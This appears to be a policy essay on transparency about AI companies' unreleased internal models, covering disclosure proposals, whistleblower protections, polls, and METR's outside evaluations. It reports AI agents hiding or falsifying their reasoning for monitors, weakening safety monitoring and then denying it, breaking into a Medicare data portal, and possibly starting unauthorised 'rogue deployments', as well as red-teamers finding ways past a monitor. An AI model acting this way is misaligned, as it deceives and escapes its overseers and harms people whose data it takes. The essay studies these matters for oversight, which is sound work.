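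How many months a gap in points represents depends on how fast scores are rising. Five points would be three months of progress if scores were rising by 20 points a year, and six months if they were rising by ten. The figure probably understates the lead of the best-placed insiders, because small teams may have had each model before most employees did. It also covers only one company, and a general index could miss a large difference in a particular skill, such as hacking.

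The internal scores also affect how fast AI seems to be improving. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8. An earlier estimate had already put the speed-up at about 1.7, so the extra data changed the number only slightly. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone who saw only the public models could argue that scores jumped once, when Mythos Preview arrived, with no lasting change of pace. The internal models make that argument much harder to defend.

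Mills reported in November that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. Her sources said the models were difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain in internal tests, and that some models hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it for the people monitoring them. Some sources thought these problems could be fixed, while others wanted their companies to stop training new models.

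The sources were anonymous, and worried people are probably more likely than others to talk to a reporter. But Anthropic did not dismiss the concern. Its spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". In October, *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quoted two AI policy researchers, Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who said that in many cases companies had not applied safeguards to the models they used internally. If Chan and Manning are right, the models that outsiders know least about may also have the weakest safeguards.

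### Proposals for disclosing internal use

Charnock and colleagues want developers to answer questions about what an internal model can do, how it is used, what safeguards it has and who controls it. The questions include how long the model usually works before a person steps in, what share of its changes to the training system a human expert reviews, and whether anyone has tried to get it to fool its monitors. Companies would publish short answers and give the details to regulators or auditors. They would also report scores on a few standard tests after every major update, and at least every 90 days.

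Charnock and colleagues admit that the proposal has drawbacks. Running the tests takes a lot of computing power and care. Information about which models are related could reveal a new training run well before release, so they would let companies tell auditors first and the public after a short delay. They also concede that no amount of summarising removes the risk that regulators will dislike what they read. Giving regulators a chance to object is one of the main reasons for asking companies to disclose this information, though companies may well see it as a drawback.

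Other proposals would make companies' internal use of models depend on some outside event. Brinton would let companies do AI research only with models they had already released, which is Patel's rule without the 90-day wait. Brinton accepts that this would not slow AI down enough by itself.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a post on the LessWrong forum, proposes that developers file a hash of a model's weights with an auditor and then wait before using the model for anything except safety tests. The wait would be ten days at first and perhaps 90 later. The hash would stop a company from testing one model and using another. Training could continue during the wait, because banning it would tempt developers to set aside fewer versions for testing. The post acknowledges that short tests can miss problems that appear only when many copies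 work together or one copy works for a long time. The rule would delay internal use, but the public would not necessarily learn anything from it.

### Incidents, and who acted on them

OpenAI publishes accounts of its AI agents misbehaving. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) put the total at 19 by 16 October, most of them from May or June. A few days later, ABC News reported two newer cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation.

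So far, the companies themselves have taken most of the action. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra notes that after a wave of incidents, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing down a kind of training that rewards models for success, to improve safety. She thinks the incidents also helped persuade some industry leaders that AI development should slow down. The training slowdown is a real change, but the companies chose it and can reverse it.

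The clearest case of a company fixing a problem after outsiders found it involved researchers with access that the public lacks. One researcher from each of two AI safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks trying to get past the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. They found several ways to avoid it, and also found that OpenAI had not been monitoring the training runs in which models learn by trial and error. OpenAI now says it monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, though it may have planned to do this anyway. David Rein of METR had earlier spent three weeks on a similar exercise at Anthropic and also found specific weaknesses.

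A company's silence can do more harm when an incident affects others. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a portal holding data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government only learned of it in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". By November his government was planning tougher rules.

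Disclosure therefore prompted a government to respond, but about three months late. Officials could have spent those months checking what the agent had taken and whether other systems had the same weakness. SB 53 would probably not have forced OpenAI to report the breach even to California. The law counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it kills or injures someone. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A company can easily argue that these definitions exclude a minor data breach and most of the warning signs that outsiders would want to hear about early.

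### Employees who speak up

In May 2024 a news report revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, and that people who refused could lose shares they had already earned. One employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused, expecting to lose his. Within days of the report, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's shares and released most former employees from the agreements. Employees had been unable to win these changes by themselves. OpenAI probably gave way after the report because it was competing for researchers and cared what they thought of it.

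On 4 June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wanted AI companies to stop enforcing such agreements against people who raised concerns about risk, to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts, and to let them criticise the company openly. If these measures failed, they wanted companies not to punish anyone who publicly disclosed confidential information about risks. They explained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

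*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommended clear protections for whistleblowers because they can reveal what companies leave out of their own disclosures. California later passed SB 53, which protects employees who work on the most serious risks if they tell the state's attorney general, federal authorities or a suitable manager that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. They don't have to show that the danger breaks another law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and keep anyone who uses it informed.

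The law doesn't protect employees who go to journalists, although the letter's last demand was for that protection. Mills's sources, for example, could not rely on the law. Someone who reports internally or to the attorney general depends on the recipient to act, and may never find out whether a state official read the complaint. Excluding journalists may be reasonable for information that would help an attacker, but it is harder to justify when an employee only wants to say that the safety team has lost its budget.

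### Public concern

Many people were uneasy about AI before most of these disclosures. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians in which 48% were worried or pessimistic about AI that generates text and images, and 38% were optimistic or excited. More recent national polls show greater alarm, though their questions and samples were different. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) puts that majority at 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, while 8% said development was too slow. Our World in Data reported a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

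Companies have not yet shown much restraint in response to these numbers. No American law stops a company from training a more powerful model or using it internally, and the state laws mostly require documentation. The main slowdowns have been voluntary. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could delay releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security.

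It is easy to tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast, and the same person may use a chatbot at work that afternoon. A worried voter may care more about prices or healthcare when choosing a senator. Politicians also hear from companies that want to grow and from officials who fear losing to China. The polls do suggest that most voters would not oppose a legislator's proposal for firmer limits. They don't show that the disclosures caused the concern, since people also worry about jobs, fraud and their children.

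### What METR's first report left out

Companies can also share information with evaluators who publish their conclusions. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning. The companies also answered a detailed questionnaire on what their models could do, how staff used the models and how the company monitored them, according to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a summary of the project. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which confidential facts METR could use in the public version.

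METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It did not think the agents could make one that would survive a serious effort to shut it down, but expected this to become easier for them within months. No outsider could have reached this conclusion from public models alone. The companies could not veto the final report, an improvement on some earlier arrangements.

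But the companies had other ways to influence it. Any company could have left the project before approving its information, and METR would not have revealed that it had ever taken part. The four that stayed may therefore be those with the least to hide, and readers can't tell whether any others left. METR mentioned the companies' redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. METR explained that its work depends on good relations with them.

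METR deserves credit for disclosing all this. Readers can learn from the report roughly how dangerous internal agents were in March, but because of the omissions they can't learn which of the four companies was the most careless. Customers, investors and regulators would need to know that to put pressure on any of the companies.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to go further and let in embedded evaluators, outside assessors with nearly the same access as employees. They would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments and report incidents. He compared them to the supervisors that governments place inside some banks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the usual practice of testing a finished model just before release could not have caught the agents that broke into Hugging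 Face, because that problem arose much earlier. Apollo carries out such evaluations, so it benefits if companies agree to them.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive this access. Anthropic made the usual case for auditing, which is that outsiders can examine what the company cannot safely publish and report their conclusions. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judged that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised in September.

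METR's November assessment of Anthropic is the first substantial test of how much the public learns from such access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people to it for 11 weeks. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal records, but did not ask to try the unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

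The access exposed a difference between what Anthropic had told the public and what it had told METR. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement may have been true, but most readers would have taken it to mean a factor well below two.

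This mattered because Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for such acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but called it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Outsiders with only the public version would have had little basis for saying so.

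Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and describe the missing evidence in general terms. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. His defence of them is plausible, since a detailed account of how Anthropic sped up its research could contain algorithmic secrets. But the same details would help outsiders judge whether the company was losing control of the process, and Anthropic decided which concern mattered more.

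### Is this transparency washing?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) makes the harshest accusation that embedded evaluators amount to transparency washing, or disclosure without effect. Gyges answers no to the title's question and calls the arrangement "a fig leaf". METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands, and METR says some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. It takes no money from the companies but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges thinks would be worth millions of dollars. Anthropic can also withdraw METR's access whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't send its supervisor away. Gyges suspects that the arrangement will make real regulation less likely, because it lets the company claim that someone is already watching.

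The complaint that evaluators are too friendly is the easiest to test, because METR has published its judgements. METR (2025) found the redactions in an earlier Anthropic report justified on balance. But in May, METR (2026) said that a later report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from AI doing research was very low, and in November it disagreed with Anthropic about the threshold. An evaluator that existed only to reassure people would probably not have published either criticism. The criticisms don't show that METR is as hard on Anthropic as an evaluator with no ties to the company would be, because readers don't know what METR decided to leave out.

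Cotra's more general reply is that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outside scientists can form their own views and see which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly. An evaluator then wouldn't have to be above suspicion, because other people could check its work. Publication would also let companies copy each other's safety methods, which they find legally and socially difficult to share in private.

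That is a good answer to Gyges when the evidence is public, but the November redactions removed much of the protection it relies on. METR itself said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Evaluators can see a great deal and still give the public little it can verify. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes a similar distinction in its title.

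The charge of transparency washing therefore seems too strong so far, though it could become fair. Outsiders have found weaknesses that companies then worked on, and have corrected a misleading impression about the pace of research, but they have no power to stop a company from using a model. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on development decisions.

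A government could provide some of that leverage without making the secrets public. The journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz wants legislators to see METR's full report. Legislators could then compare the redacted evidence with what the company has told voters, and Anthropic could not respond by ending their access. They would need expert help to understand the evidence, and some of them might leak it, but unlike METR they could pass a law.
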